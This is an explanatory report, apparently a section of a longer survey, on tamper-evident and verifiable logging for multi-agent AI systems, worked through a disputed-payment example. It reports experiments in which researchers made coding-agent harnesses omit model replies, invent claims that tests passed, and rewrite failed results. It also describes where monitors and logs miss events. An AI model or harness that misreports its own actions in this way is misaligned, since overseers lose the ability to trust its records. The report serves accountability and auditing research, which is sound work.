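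According to Bindschaedler and colleagues, anchoring on a public blockchain is worthwhile mainly when the parties to a dispute haven't agreed in advance on a neutral party. They did not test it against other methods. They think a hash chain on storage that can't be overwritten is enough for a company's own audits, and that a transparency log or time-stamping authority may be cheaper and simpler than a blockchain for parties with an agreed auditor. The company in the payment case already has contracts with its supplier and with the firm that runs G, so it could name an authority in those contracts and would have little need for a blockchain.

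The order of anchors is also poor evidence for the order of events. Brömme (2026), in *A Black Box for Agentic Processes*, notes that the order of anchors may depend on fees, batching and network delays. If P and X anchored their records separately, the anchor for X's payment could appear on the blockchain before the anchor for P's instruction.

A hash chain has a similar weakness, because it preserves the order in which the recording software received the entries. If R's harness submits its warning late, the warning will appear after the payment in the chain, and every later check will confirm that order. Bindschaedler and colleagues' recorder marks calls that ran at the same time, so that readers don't assume an earlier entry caused a later one.

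### Which mechanism detects which kind of tampering?

None of these methods makes a log complete or true. Brömme warns, for instance, that compromised software could suppress a real message and anchor a harmless substitute.

In the table, "yes" means that a careful reader with the right material can detect the tampering. From the third row down, this applies only to entries that a checkpoint, token or anchor already covers. In those rows, backdating is detectable only if the false time is earlier than that of a checkpoint, token or anchor that does not cover the entry.

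| Mechanism | Editing | Truncation | Backdating | Equivocation | Omission at the time of writing | False content |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hash chain or Merkle tree that only the operator holds | Only if the editor doesn't recompute the hashes | No | No | No | No | No |
| Forward-secure keys, with an operator who destroys the old ones | Yes, for periods that ended before the break-in | Only if the reader knows how many entries to expect | Yes, for periods that ended before the break-in | No | No | No |
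| Checkpoints that another party holds | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only if the holders compare them | No | No |
| Regular timestamp tokens that the operator keeps | Yes, for changes after the token's date | No | Yes, if the operator produces the earlier tokens | No | No | No |
| Transparency log with witnesses | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if enough witnesses are honest | No | No |
| Blockchain anchors | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the reader knows the right identity | No | No |

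## How can records signed by several agents be combined into one verifiable trace?

The company and the firm that runs G can each keep a tamper-evident log, and an auditor can verify both. But verifying the logs doesn't show whether X's and G's entries for the payment call refer to the same message, or which entry came first. An auditor can check both if agents sign their messages and include in each one the hashes of the messages they acted on.

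### One signed handoff

The table follows P's instruction as far as G. The four-character hashes are invented, and each covers a whole record, including its signature.

| Record | Signer | Contents | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | P | Task 81: pay 30517724 | 4a7d |
| Receipt | X | Received 4a7d | c91b |
| Request | X | Pay 30517724, following c91b | 08fe |
| Payment record | G | Received 08fe, paid 30517724 | 6d32 |

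X couldn't have put 4a7d in its receipt before P signed the instruction, because the hash depends on every byte of the signed instruction, including a signature only P's key can produce. Nobody can feasibly guess a 256-bit hash in advance. By the same argument, the receipt came before the request, and the request came before G's record. So P signed the instruction before G signed the payment record, whatever the clocks on their machines showed.

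The hash needs to cover P's signature because an instruction to pay a regular supplier is easy to predict. If 4a7d covered only the text, X could have computed it a day early and signed a receipt for an instruction that P never sent. Without the task number, X could also take last month's instruction to pay the same supplier and present it as this month's.

*Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Hop-by-Hop Task Decomposition* (2026) describes a system in which each signed message contains the hash of the previous one, the task identifier, the result so far, the remaining work and a list of the agents allowed to take part. The receiver can check either the latest sender's signature alone or every signature and hash back to the start. The full check takes more work but also detects changes made earlier in the chain.

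A single hash per message is enough when a task passes from agent to agent in a line. P received two messages from R, so a later message from P might need two hashes. The hashes then link the messages into a graph, which gives a happens-before relation like that of vector clocks. Unlike a vector clock's counters, a hash also fixes a message's content. If P's instruction is missing from the trace and somebody later produces it, an investigator can confirm that it is genuine by checking it against the hash 4a7d in X's receipt.

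R's signature and a receipt from P would prove that P received the warning, but no hash connects the warning to X's request. The warning and the payment are still concurrent, as they were with vector clocks.

If P had forwarded the warning, X could leave the warning's hash out of the request, just as it could leave the warning out of a vector clock. P's log entry for sending the warning wouldn't show that it arrived. According to *Policy-Controlled Offline-Verifiable Accountability for Cross-Organization Agent Messaging* (2026), a claim that the recipient received a message needs a signed receipt, because proof that the message is in a log supports only a claim that somebody logged it. P would also need to show where the receipt falls in X's log, or X could say that the warning arrived after the payment.

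### If P and X share a key

If one harness runs both P and X and holds both of their keys, it can write the instruction and the receipt whenever it likes, without waiting for anyone else's signature. X might have decided to pay on its own, and the harness might have added an instruction from P afterwards to justify that decision. The hashes would show that the harness wrote the instruction before the receipt, but not that P made a separate decision. Two harnesses whose operators collude can do the same.

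G's signature limits what they can invent. X's request contains the receipt's hash, which depends on the instruction, so the instruction, receipt and request all existed before G signed. The company therefore can't replace the instruction after the money goes missing. If the request had left out that hash, G's record would cover only the request, and the company could write a matching instruction weeks later.

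*Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes Sello, a protocol that relies on outsiders' signatures. Every service an agent calls signs a receipt with its own key, encrypts the contents so that only the agent's owner can read them, and publishes the result in a public transparency log. The receipt includes hashes of the call's input and output, so if X's request contained c91b, G's receipt would also cover P's instruction. Sello needs at least one honest service, and Figuera acknowledges that services currently have no reason to issue receipts.

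### PeerReview

A dishonest agent may refuse to sign a receipt, or sign one and later deny it. *PeerReview* (Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel, 2007) is designed for networks where different organisations run the machines and may not trust each other. Each machine has a known key pair and keeps a hash-chained log of the messages it sends and receives. Other machines, called witnesses, check its log.

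If P forwarded R's warning to X, PeerReview would handle it as follows:

1. P logs the message and sends it with a signed commitment, which contains the log entry's sequence number and the hash of P's log up to that entry.
2. X checks the commitment, logs the message and returns an acknowledgement with a commitment to its own log.
3. P and X later forward each other's commitments to the witnesses responsible for checking them.

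X's commitment fixes the warning's place in X's log. If X acknowledges the warning as entry 7 and logs the payment as entry 8, it can't later present a log with the two reversed. If X deletes entry 7 and denies receiving the warning, its log no longer matches the commitment, and P can prove this to anyone.

If X never acknowledges the warning, P sends it to X's witnesses, who pass it on. A machine that still doesn't respond becomes "suspected" rather than "exposed", because a slow network would look the same. X can clear itself by acknowledging the message.

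X might also keep two histories, showing P a log with the warning and G a log without it. P and G both forward X's commitments to the same witnesses. A witness then asks X for all entries between the earliest and latest commitments. No single hash chain can match commitments from both histories, so the witness can use X's signatures to show that X kept two. PeerReview makes this comparison routine, whereas the auditor and insurer in the earlier equivocation example had to decide to compare checkpoints.

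PeerReview never exposes an honest machine. If a dishonest machine's misconduct affects an honest one, PeerReview eventually exposes or permanently suspects either the culprit or an accomplice. This guarantee requires that each machine or at least one of its witnesses is honest. If up to 10% of 1,000 machines may be dishonest, each machine needs 100 witnesses to ensure this. According to the paper's formula, five are enough if the operators accept a 1% chance that some machine has only dishonest witnesses.

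Haeberlen and colleagues measured the overhead on ordinary servers. An empty request to a file server took 1.6 ms on average instead of 0.08 ms, mostly because of signatures. With two witnesses per server, throughput fell to about a third, since every server also had to check two others. In an email system, five witnesses per machine raised network traffic from 18 to 80.5 kilobits per second.

An extra 1.5 ms would hardly affect an agent that waits seconds for a model. Confidentiality is probably a bigger obstacle. Other participants can audit a machine's log, so Haeberlen and colleagues advise keeping sensitive information out of the part of the system that PeerReview checks. But much of what an investigator would want from an agent's log is sensitive, including prompts, supplier details and account numbers.

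### Replaying a language model

PeerReview's witnesses also check whether a machine behaved correctly. A witness starts its own copy of the machine's software from a saved state, feeds it the logged inputs, and compares the results with the logged outputs. In one test, three machines falsely denied holding a file they were supposed to store. PeerReview exposed them after their first false replies.

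Replay works only if the same inputs always produce the same outputs. Developers can often arrange this for ordinary programs by logging random seeds, clock readings and the order in which parallel jobs finish. It is harder for language models, which may give different answers to the same prompt even when set to always choose the most probable next word.

*Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports an explanation from the company Thinking Machines Lab of how batching can change a model's output. A server processes several users' prompts in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the processor adds numbers. Because computers round the result of each addition, a different order can give a slightly different total, which may be enough to change the chosen word. *DiFR* (2025) explains that in models that send different words through different specialised components,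 the route can also depend on other users' text.

Exact replay is possible, but it slows generation. Thinking Machines Lab got identical outputs in 1,000 runs of a small model using software that reduced throughput by about 61.5%, and another team later cut the loss to about 34%. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a system that generates text in the usual way, then recomputes it in a fixed order before releasing it. If the two versions differ, the system corrects the text. The overhead depends mainly on how many requests need this recomputation.

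A witness would also need the same model, software and type of processor. According to DiFR, verifiers would rely on statistical tests where these differ. A company that rents its model from a provider usually can't supply an identical setup, so its witnesses would get a probability rather than proof.

It may be more practical to log the model's answer as an input and replay only the harness. If the model asked to pay account 30517724, the witness could check that the harness sent that number to G. This would catch a harness that changed the number, but not one that logged an answer the model never gave. Haeberlen and colleagues describe the same problem with a weather station that reports a light breeze as a gale. It would help if the model's provider were willing to sign each answer.

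Even an exact replay shows only that X followed its software. If the model misread the warning and paid anyway, the replay would repeat the mistake and reveal no fault.

### Logs that commit to one another

*Secure History Preservation Through Timeline Entanglement* (Maniatis and Baker, 2002) describes a way to link whole logs rather than individual messages. Suppose the company and G's firm exchange checkpoints regularly. The company sends its latest signed checkpoint, with proof that it extends the previous one. G's firm checks the proof, stores the checkpoint in its own log, and returns a receipt proving that its own next checkpoint covers the company's. G's firm sends its checkpoints to the company in the same way.

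Suppose G's firm confirms the company's checkpoint 40, then logs the payment. The company receives the firm's next checkpoint and includes it in its own checkpoint 41. The company can then prove, without trusting the firm's clock, that the firm logged the payment after checkpoint 40 and before checkpoint 41. If the firm later closes, the company can still prove this from its own copies.

The interval is only as short as the time between exchanges. Checkpoints a minute apart can't order events within a payment that takes 22 ms, so ordering those events still requires signed handoffs. In Maniatis and Baker's tests, entanglement among a few hundred services used roughly 2 to 8% of an ordinary computer's processing power.

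Entanglement doesn't expose a service that keeps two histories, because the basic scheme never compares them. G's firm could entangle one version of its log with the company's and another with an auditor's. Maniatis and Baker argue that the damage is limited, since a dishonest service can prevent others from placing its own events in time but can't reverse the order of events in honest services' logs. That is still a serious loss for the payment, because the disputed events may be the ones that nobody can place in time.

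### Current designs for agents

Several designs from 2026 apply these methods to AI agents. Two are drafts submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many internet standards. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) defines a log entry for each action, and *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) defines a record of a whole session. The table compares these drafts with the Agent Flight Recorder by Bindschaedler and colleagues and the "black box" proposed by Brömme.

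| | Agent Audit Trail | Verifiable Agent Conversation Records | Agent Flight Recorder | Black box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main fields | Agent, action, outcome, trust level, whether the entry came before or after the action | Model, messages, tool calls and results, reasoning | Proposed action, policy checks, human approval, execution, effects, sources, software versions, delegation | Sender, recipient, policy, approval, hashes of the message and its context |
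| Signature | Optional, on each entry | One for the whole session | On the transaction that anchors each batch | Suggested for each entry |
| Key holder | The agent or, preferably, a separate recorder | Whoever issues the record | The recorder | Authorised components, possibly with keys in hardware |
| Order | Hash chain within a session | Position in a list | Hash chain and counter, with a mark for parallel calls | Sequence numbers and a hash chain |
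| Link to another agent | Session identifier and hash of the task | The other agent's message, logged as input | Hash of the entry in the requesting agent's log | Hash of an earlier event |
| External anchor | Optional timestamp token | Transparency log | Blockchain | Blockchain |

The Flight Recorder comes closest to covering the handoff between P and X, because X's entry would contain the hash of P's entry. It also recommends a signed token stating what P authorised X to do when work crosses company boundaries. Sharif's format has an entry for delegating a task but none for accepting one, so P's log alone couldn't prove that X received the instruction.

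Sharif requires some systems to log an authorisation before moving money. The entry has a field that marks it as written before the payment, but the recorder fills in that field itself. If X's request to G included the hash of the entry, G's signed record would prove that the entry existed before G processed the payment.

Sharif also requires that timestamps within a session never go backwards, and a verifier must report any violation as a critical integrity error. If X's clock ran fast and software stepped it back, the next entry could break this rule even though nobody had tampered with the log.

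In the format by Birkholz and colleagues, a single signature fixes the list of events as it stood at signing. It doesn't show that the harness wrote the entries in that order, or during the session. The signed file also has a header with the session's start and end times, but the signature doesn't cover them. Anyone could change those times without invalidating the signature, so an investigator should rely on the times inside the signed record.

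*A2A-ForensicTrace* (Alshammari, Assiri and Bahsi, 2026) deals with a later stage, when investigators can no longer access the agents' systems. Its software turns captured messages into records, infers how the records are related, and puts both the records and their relationships under a single signed root. This protects the relationships from later changes, even if the software inferred them incorrectly.

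### Tests and status

Bindschaedler and colleagues tested the Flight Recorder mostly on simulated agent activity. The median time to record an event was 48 microseconds, compared with 20 for plain logging, and each event took up 512 bytes instead of 272. The slowest 1% of events took about 30 ms or more, because closing a batch of 100 events requires building a Merkle tree and signing a transaction. These times exclude sending the transaction to the blockchain. The team also replayed 38 events from five real runs of a coding agent and found a similar pattern of overhead.

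Adding Merkle trees let the system detect changes to the final entry that the hash chain alone had missed. The team also tested how easily an investigator could find relevant entries after a simulated attack. A keyword search of plain logs for safety checks returned 79 matches, of which one was relevant, while a search of the Flight Recorder's structured fields returned only the relevant entry. The researchers wrote both the incidents and the queries, and they compared their system with plain logs rather than an established audit product. The search result is therefore better evidence for structured fields than for cryptography.

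Brömme's working paper, dated 3 September 2026, describes an architecture rather than a finished system, and it includes no performance or security tests.

Neither IETF format is a standard. Anyone can submit an individual draft, and it expires within six months unless it is updated. According to the IETF's page for the first version of Agent Audit Trail, from March 2026, Sharif is the only author and the draft is not in the process for official publication. The second version appeared on 19 August 2026 and is valid until 19 February 2027.

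*Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* expired on 29 August 2026, apparently without a newer version. It was presented at the IETF's 125th meeting, and slides from the 126th propose adding the format to vCon, an existing project for recording conversations. Birkholz also co-wrote a related draft, *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026), which is valid until March 2027.

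### The same message in different bytes

In JSON, the text format that many agent tools use, `{"amount":100}` and `{"amount": 100.0}` mean the same thing but have different hashes. If P signs the first and X's software stores the second, a genuine instruction will fail verification.

Sharif requires the JSON Canonicalization Scheme, which encodes equivalent JSON objects as the same bytes. Bindschaedler and colleagues use a fixed version of CBOR, a compact binary format, because they consider JSON's rules for numbers and characters too error-prone. Birkholz and colleagues sign the record's bytes as they are, which works as long as nobody reformats them.

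Two different records can also end up with the same canonical form. The JSON scheme treats numbers as floating-point values, which can't represent every whole number above about 9 quadrillion. If software stores the account numbers 9007199254740992 and 9007199254740993 as numbers, both get the same canonical form and therefore the same hash. Storing account numbers as text avoids this.

### Who can use the key?

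Whoever controls an agent's harness can normally sign as that agent. Figuera reviewed other systems that issue receipts for agents' actions and found that most leave the signing key with the agent, its platform or a gateway run by the same operator.

*InterSAGE* (2026) proposes keeping the signing key in a separate component, called a kernel, that the agent's code can't read or alter. Someone who manipulates the language model can't steal the key or rewrite old entries. However, the kernel signs whatever the agent does, so a payment made under an attacker's influence would still get a valid signature.

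In *AGTP-LOG* (2026), an individual IETF draft, the platform that operates the log signs the entries, and the agent has no access to the key. This protects the log from the agent but not from the platform, which the company under investigation might run. Brömme suggests splitting a key so that several components must cooperate to sign, but warns that this helps little if all the parts are in the same compromised environment.

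When somebody steals a key, its owner can revoke it, but a reader must still decide which old signatures to trust. A thief who steals X's key on Tuesday can sign a receipt and date it Monday. Figuera's solution is to use the time the transparency log accepted a record, rather than the time the signer wrote. If the company revokes the key on Wednesday, the backdated receipt counts only if the log accepted it before the revocation, so receipts the thief logged on Tuesday may still pass. The rule also makes it harder for the company to disown an inconvenient signature by later claiming that the key was stolen.

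### Signatures that have to last

PeerReview used 1,024-bit RSA keys, the recommended length in 2007. RSA is secure only while nobody can factor a large number in the public key. Researchers factored an 829-bit number of this kind in 2020. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology had already ruled out creating signatures with 1,024-bit RSA keys after 2013 (SP 800-131A).

Someone who breaks an old key can sign a new instruction in P's name and give it any date. A 1,024-bit signature is therefore no longer strong evidence by itself, even on a genuine record from 2007. Sharif's format and Sello use elliptic-curve signatures, which don't depend on factoring, so progress in factoring doesn't directly weaken them. A powerful enough quantum computer would break both types.

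A company can preserve old evidence by getting a timestamp token before the key becomes breakable. The token covers the original record and its signature, and is signed with a stronger method. A later reader can then see that the signature existed when only P could have made it. The company has to repeat the process before the new method becomes weak.

Hash functions also become less secure over time. PeerReview and Maniatis and Baker's system both used SHA-1, and researchers have since found different files with the same SHA-1 hash. If P had two instructions with the same hash, it could get X's receipt for one and later produce the other. Renewal must therefore include rehashing the full records with a stronger function, which is possible only while somebody still has them.

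## Can a log that verifies still omit or invent events?

Every hash and signature in X's log will still verify if X's harness calls the payment gateway and writes no entry, or if it signs an entry for something that never happened.

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) grades records on four levels of protection: none, append-only, hash-chained and signed. X's log could reach the top level and still omit the payment, because the scale measures integrity, not completeness.

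### Two histories with the same log

Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, proves what this means for an auditor. Suppose the company claims that every payment X made in March went to an account its finance team had already verified. The auditor has X's signed log and the finance team's complete list of verified accounts. Both of these histories fit what the auditor has:

| What X did in March | Payments in X's log | Is the claim true? |
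|---|---|---|
| Made 40 payments, all to verified accounts | 40 | Yes |
| Made the same 40 payments and one to the unverified account 30517724 | The same 40 | No |

Zhao defines a checking method as sound if it never confirms a false claim or rejects a true one. The auditor has the same records in both histories, so any method must give the same answer in both. Confirming the claim would be wrong if X made 41 payments, and rejecting it would be wrong if X made 40, so a sound method can only report that the records are insufficient to decide.

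The argument holds however well the harness protects its log. The harness signs and chains the same 40 entries either way, and an outsider's checkpoint is a fingerprint of those 40. More generally, if X could have made a forbidden payment without changing any record the auditor reads, no sound method can confirm that X made none.

### Three verdicts

Zhao allows three verdicts on a claim that every action followed a policy:

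- **Contradicted:** the records establish that at least one authentic action broke the policy.
- **Supported:** there is evidence that the records captured every relevant action, and each action followed the policy.
- **Undecidable:** the records establish neither, and the auditor names the one that is missing.

Before reading any records, the auditor and the company must agree on the version of the policy, the actions and period it covers, the records needed and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. A claim such as "Our agent is safe" fails at this stage because it specifies none of these.

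G's log, which another firm writes, shows 41 payments from X, including the one to 30517724. That account isn't on the finance team's complete list, so the payment contradicts the claim. It would do so even if G had lost half of its log for March.

Confirmation requires much more evidence. Even if G's log showed only the 40 payments to verified accounts, the auditor would still need evidence that the log was complete for March and that X had no other way to pay, such as a second gateway.

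The finance team's list has to be complete because the violation is a missing entry. If the team had lost a week of its records, it might have verified 30517724 during that week, and no one could tell whether this payment was a violation.

G's record must also show who sent the payment. Zhao describes a signed log that records three emails and passes every check, while the mail gateway shows four from the agent's account. The agent may have sent the fourth outside its logged path, the log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the same account. The verdict on that email is undecidable until another record identifies the sender. For the payment, X's signature on its request to G would narrow the possible senders to whoever controls X's key.

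Approvals need independent records too. If policy requires a person to approve each payment, a "confirmed" entry written by X's own interface isn't enough to show that someone did. Zhao asks for a record from a separate authorisation system that covers the specific details, here the account and the amount. Even that record wouldn't show whether the person understood what they were approving.

Financial auditors test separately whether recorded events happened (occurrence) and whether all events were recorded (completeness). To test completeness, they start from outside sources, such as confirmations from third parties, and trace them into the company's books. Someone checking an agent's log often has no such source. Zhao's cases are constructed for teaching, and nobody has yet tested the method on real audits.

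### Losses without dishonesty

A log can also lose entries without any dishonesty and still verify. Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, tested a service that decides whether to allow an agent's tool call. The service writes each decision to a hash chain before it answers. If it can't write the entry, it returns an error, and a client with strict settings refuses the call.

Shaw ran the service 70 times, deliberately crashing, freezing, slowing or disconnecting a component in all but five runs. A separate program compared the chain with the clients' list of the answers they received. None of the 155,946 requests received a decision that was missing from the chain.

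Shaw then changed one setting so that the database confirmed each write before saving it to disk. In five runs with a database crash, the chains lost a total of seven decisions that clients had already received, at least one in each run. All five chains still verified, because the lost entries were the newest.

The chain could also overstate what had happened. In the 70 runs, it contained decisions for 287 requests that never received an answer. Another 4,548 decisions took more than two seconds to arrive, by which time a normal client would have stopped waiting. A strict client would not have made those calls, so an entry that allows X to pay doesn't show that X paid. Shaw ran everything on one laptop and assumed that the operator was honest and that every call went through the service.

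### What deployed harnesses record

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined the source code of 16 agent frameworks, including OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. None kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. Three kept an append-only log written by the framework itself, one of them with a checksum. The other thirteen kept no such log.

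A language model examined the frameworks and had to quote a file and line for every finding. A model from another company also found no framework that met the standard, and agreed with 15 of the 16 individual verdicts. People checked some of the first model's findings about other features, but not these verdicts. The study left out products whose source code isn't public, such as Claude Code.

The team then tested whether a hash chain would have helped. They added one to aider, a tool for writing code, and made aider keep false records. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it invented a statement by the model that all the tests had passed. The hash chain verified on all 28 records, but a separate record kept outside the harness, which the team calls a ledger, exposed all of them as false.

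Some records were incomplete without any interference. SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness, accepts one tool call at a time. If the model sends several in one reply, SWE-agent rejects them all and prompts the model for a single call, but saves neither the reply nor the rejection. It does the same when a call contains an argument it doesn't accept. In 28 runs with GPT-5.5, the records of 19 lacked tool calls that the model had made, with 37 of 412 calls missing in total.

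SWE-agent never carried out the refused calls, so the records omitted no completed action, but leaving the calls out could still mislead an investigator. For example, X's model might request an account check and a payment in one reply, have both refused by the harness, and then request only the payment. The saved record would show no attempt to check the account.

Such gaps were uncommon outside SWE-agent. The team found 33 misleading records among 365 unaltered ones from five harnesses, and 31 of the 33 came from SWE-agent. But a reader with only the record can't tell whether it is misleading.

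### Can a careful reader tell?

Dai and colleagues also tested whether people and language models could find such problems by reading the records closely. Five harnesses each attempted 14 coding tasks twice, using Claude Sonnet 5. Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro then read the records. With each record, the models also received the output of the failing test before the run and the final changes to the code, neither of which the harness had written.

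Sonnet identified the fault that the agent had been trying to fix in 91% of runs, DeepSeek in 81% and Gemini in 74%. When given only the final code, none of them exceeded 17%. Five people read one record for each task, and the majority named the fault correctly in 11 of the 14 tasks.

Readers did much worse at noticing false records. The team copied 115 records and removed, rewrote or added something in one place in each copy. Readers judged one copy at a time, without the original beside it.

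| Reader | Altered copies called altered | Unaltered copies called altered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| People, by majority of three | 37% | 10% |

Gemini caught the most alterations partly because it tended to flag everything, altered or not. The alterations were fairly subtle. Before using them, the team checked that a strong model couldn't reliably pick out the altered copy when given both versions. Readers might catch more alterations if they were cruder.

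Omissions were especially hard to spot. The team asked two of the models directly whether the aider records were faithful. Sonnet flagged 7 of the 14 records with a missing reply as unfaithful, but also flagged 5 of 13 honest records. DeepSeek flagged 8 of the 14 records with a missing reply and 11 of 14 honest ones. The two-history argument helps explain this, since a record with a cleanly removed reply can look just like the record of an honest run.

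The invented statement about the tests was easier to catch, because no test output appeared beside it. Sonnet flagged all 14 of those records and DeepSeek flagged 11. But when the team asked Sonnet only what had happened in the run, it quoted the statement as the agent's own report all 14 times. A model asked to summarise a log may therefore repeat a false entry without flagging it.

The models also overestimated how much of their evidence had support beyond the agent's own words. Each model labelled the passages it cited as supported or unsupported. Compared with a mechanical check of who had written each passage, Sonnet overstated the supported share by 18 percentage points, DeepSeek by 46 and Gemini by 55.

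### Comparing the log with an outside ledger

A harness has to call the model and act on the computer, so Dai and colleagues' ledger records events at those two points. A proxy that relays messages between the harness and the model logs every request and reply, and a monitor logs every process that starts and every file that changes. The harness can't write to the ledger.

To compare the two accounts, software splits them into units. A unit is one piece of text from the model, the arguments of one tool call, or one tool output. The comparison runs in both directions:

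1. If a unit is in the ledger but not in the harness's record, the harness omitted it.
2. If a unit is in the record but not in the ledger, the harness invented or changed it.

If X's model asked to pay 30517724 and the harness recorded 30517789, the second check would flag 30517789 as a number the model never sent. If the harness left out the request, only the first check would reveal the omission. Detecting an invented approval would require the second check, because the record would still contain everything in the ledger.

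The software needs a short set of rules for reading each harness's format. It also needs exemptions for text that a harness legitimately writes itself or never sends to the model, because this ordinary bookkeeping would otherwise look like fabrication.

The fairest test used 84 new runs with GPT-5.5 on three harnesses. The team set all the rules and exemptions before the first run. An earlier test used records from five harnesses running DeepSeek, but the team wrote some of the exemptions after seeing those records. In both tests, the software checked each record without access to the unaltered original.

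| Result | GPT-5.5 runs, rules fixed first | DeepSeek runs |
|---|---|---|
| Additions found | 19 of 19 | 38 of 43 |
| Rewrites found | 16 of 17 | 28 of 28 |
| Omissions found | 29 of 30 | 43 of 44 |
| All alterations found | 64 of 66 | 109 of 115 |
| Unaltered records wrongly flagged | 0 of 84 | 1 of 115 with all exemptions, 37 of 115 with only those named beforehand |

Most of the 37 false alarms occurred because the last tool output of a run often never goes back to the model, so the proxy never sees it and the software flagged it as invented. Exempting these outputs stopped those false alarms but left the software unable to check them. The one rewrite it missed in the GPT-5.5 runs changed a final test result from "failed" to "passed".

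The zero in the table refers to the check for invented or changed units. The check for omissions correctly flagged 15 of the 84 unaltered records, because SWE-agent had dropped tool calls from all 15. The rules were also strict enough to raise an alarm, since the software flagged all 199 unaltered records that the team compared with ledgers from runs of different tasks.

The team later tested the other two harnesses with GPT-5.5 under the same fixed rules. The software found 52 of the 56 alterations and flagged none of the 56 unaltered records. A separate adversarial test exposed a weakness in the original rules, which the team then repaired.

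These results are strong evidence that an outside ledger can expose a false record, at least for coding agents on short tasks. No run lasted more than seven minutes or involved several agents exchanging messages. The same method should still help with the payment, because messages between agents normally reach a model as part of its prompt.

### What each observer can see

Someone investigating the payment would want to know what input the models received, what requests they output and what happened to the money, but no single observer sees all of this.

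| Question | Model proxy | Provider's copy | Operating-system monitor | Gateway G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did P's model receive R's warning? | Yes | Yes, if the provider kept the call | Not normally | No |
| Which account did X's model ask to pay? | Yes | Yes, if the provider kept the call | Not normally | No |
| Did X's machine contact G? | No | No | Usually | Yes |
| Which account did G pay? | No | No | No | Yes |

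**The model proxy** records the text sent to P's model, so it can show whether R's warning was still in the prompt, which a vector clock can't. The record doesn't prove where the text came from, because the harness writes the prompt. To check the source, the investigator could look for the same warning in the output of R's model.

A harness can also feed the same false data to the model and the log. Dai and colleagues built one that changed failed test results to passes before they reached either. The change took effect in 11 of 14 runs, and the proxy logged the false results because the model had received them. The monitor on the computer had logged each test process's exit code, the number that signals success or failure. Checking these codes revealed the changed results in all 11 runs and raised no alarms in 14 ordinary runs.

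**The provider's copy** matters if the company controls the proxy. Some model providers store the calls they receive, and customers can't edit those copies. For the 84 GPT-5.5 runs, the team retrieved the provider's copies of all 708 calls within 24 hours, and every one matched the ledger exactly. For the two harnesses tested later, the provider returned copies of only 426 of 584 calls. An investigator checking months after a payment may find even fewer.

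**An operating-system monitor** records processes, files and network connections regardless of what the agents report. *ExecWeave* (Wong and Chen, 2026) presents software that joins these records to agents' traces. The software's portable version takes snapshots of running processes at regular intervals, so it can miss a process that starts and ends between snapshots.

Wong and Chen measured how often this happens in 30 runs per setting. With a snapshot every 20 ms, the fastest setting, the monitor detected a process lasting about 16 ms in 18 runs. With a snapshot every 500 ms, it never detected the 16 ms process, and it detected one lasting about 263 ms in only 13 runs. If X's payment tool runs as a separate process for a few milliseconds, its absence from the monitor's record is only weak evidence that X didn't pay.

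Seeing a process also doesn't reveal which agent started it. ExecWeave looks for processes that match an agent's command within three seconds of the tool call. It links the two only if it finds exactly one match, and labels the link as inferred and not causal. But when Wong and Chen removed the true process from the data and left a similar one, ExecWeave could link the agent's command to the wrong process.

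When they tested the software on AutoGen, a real multi-agent framework, it linked three agents to the same operating-system process because AutoGen ran them together. If R, P and X shared a process in this way, the monitor alone couldn't identify which of them had contacted G.

Monitoring can also slow programs down. ExecWeave's portable version increased running time by 62% to 409% on three small workloads that wrote many files and started many processes. The largest increase was on a job that normally took less than a tenth of a second. The relative slowdown would probably be smaller for an agent that spends most of its time waiting for a model. ExecWeave can also trace system calls on Linux, which lets it connect supported file and network activity to a particular process. Wong and Chen didn't compare running times for this option under controlled conditions.

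*AgentSight* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor that combines much of what the proxy and the process monitor provide. It uses eBPF, a technology for running small, checked programs inside the operating system, to read encrypted traffic at the point where the agent's machine handles the unencrypted text. It also records the agent's requests to the operating system. But neither kind of monitor can record what happens inside another company's server, so either could show a connection to G but not what G did next.

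An external gateway such as G provides the best evidence of the payment itself, because it records the effect and the details that determined it. It has no record of R's warning or why X paid.

If G publishes its signed receipts in a transparency log, the company still has to find them all. Figuera warns that someone who requests every receipt from such a log can verify the ones returned but can't tell whether any are missing. Sending each receipt to several independent logs and searching all of them would help, since a receipt would stay hidden only if it were missing from the results of every log that held it. This wouldn't help if G never issued a receipt.

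### Where independent records stop

A witness can record only the events that pass through it. *HANSARD* (2026) proposes independent witnesses at five points: calls to models, calls to tools, messages between agents, writes to memory, and delegation of tasks. Each witness numbers the events on its channel, so a missing entry leaves a gap in the numbering. But if an agent can reach a bank through a channel without a witness, a payment made that way gets no number, and its absence from the log leaves no gap.

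The remedy is to close the other channels. Dai and colleagues ran the harnesses in the GPT-5.5 test on an isolated network whose only exit was the proxy, and no outside connection succeeded in any of the 84 runs. The company could similarly give the payment credentials to a gateway instead of X. An auditor would then need to know that the gateway was working as intended. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest running it in protected hardware that can prove to an outsider which version of the software is running. This makes a bypass harder, though someone with a stolen hardware key could still produce a false proof.

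Independence can also fail because people collude. Zhao's proofs assume that the outside writer is accurate and that the audited company can't alter its records. If an employee at G's firm helped someone at the company hide the payment, both could omit it, and the auditor would again have identical records for two different histories. A bank statement held by neither firm might still reveal the payment. Collusion is also a concern when one company runs the agents, the gateway and the approval system, because the same manager may control all their logs even if separate programs write them.

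Dai and colleagues assume an honest operator for most of their tests, because the operator runs the ledger. Timestamps from a public service would expose later changes to the ledger, but not a ledger that was false from the start. The provider's copies of the messages between the harness and the model would reveal any false record of them. In the study, no outsider held a copy of what the monitor logged on the computer, including the test results that showed the harness had reported falsely.

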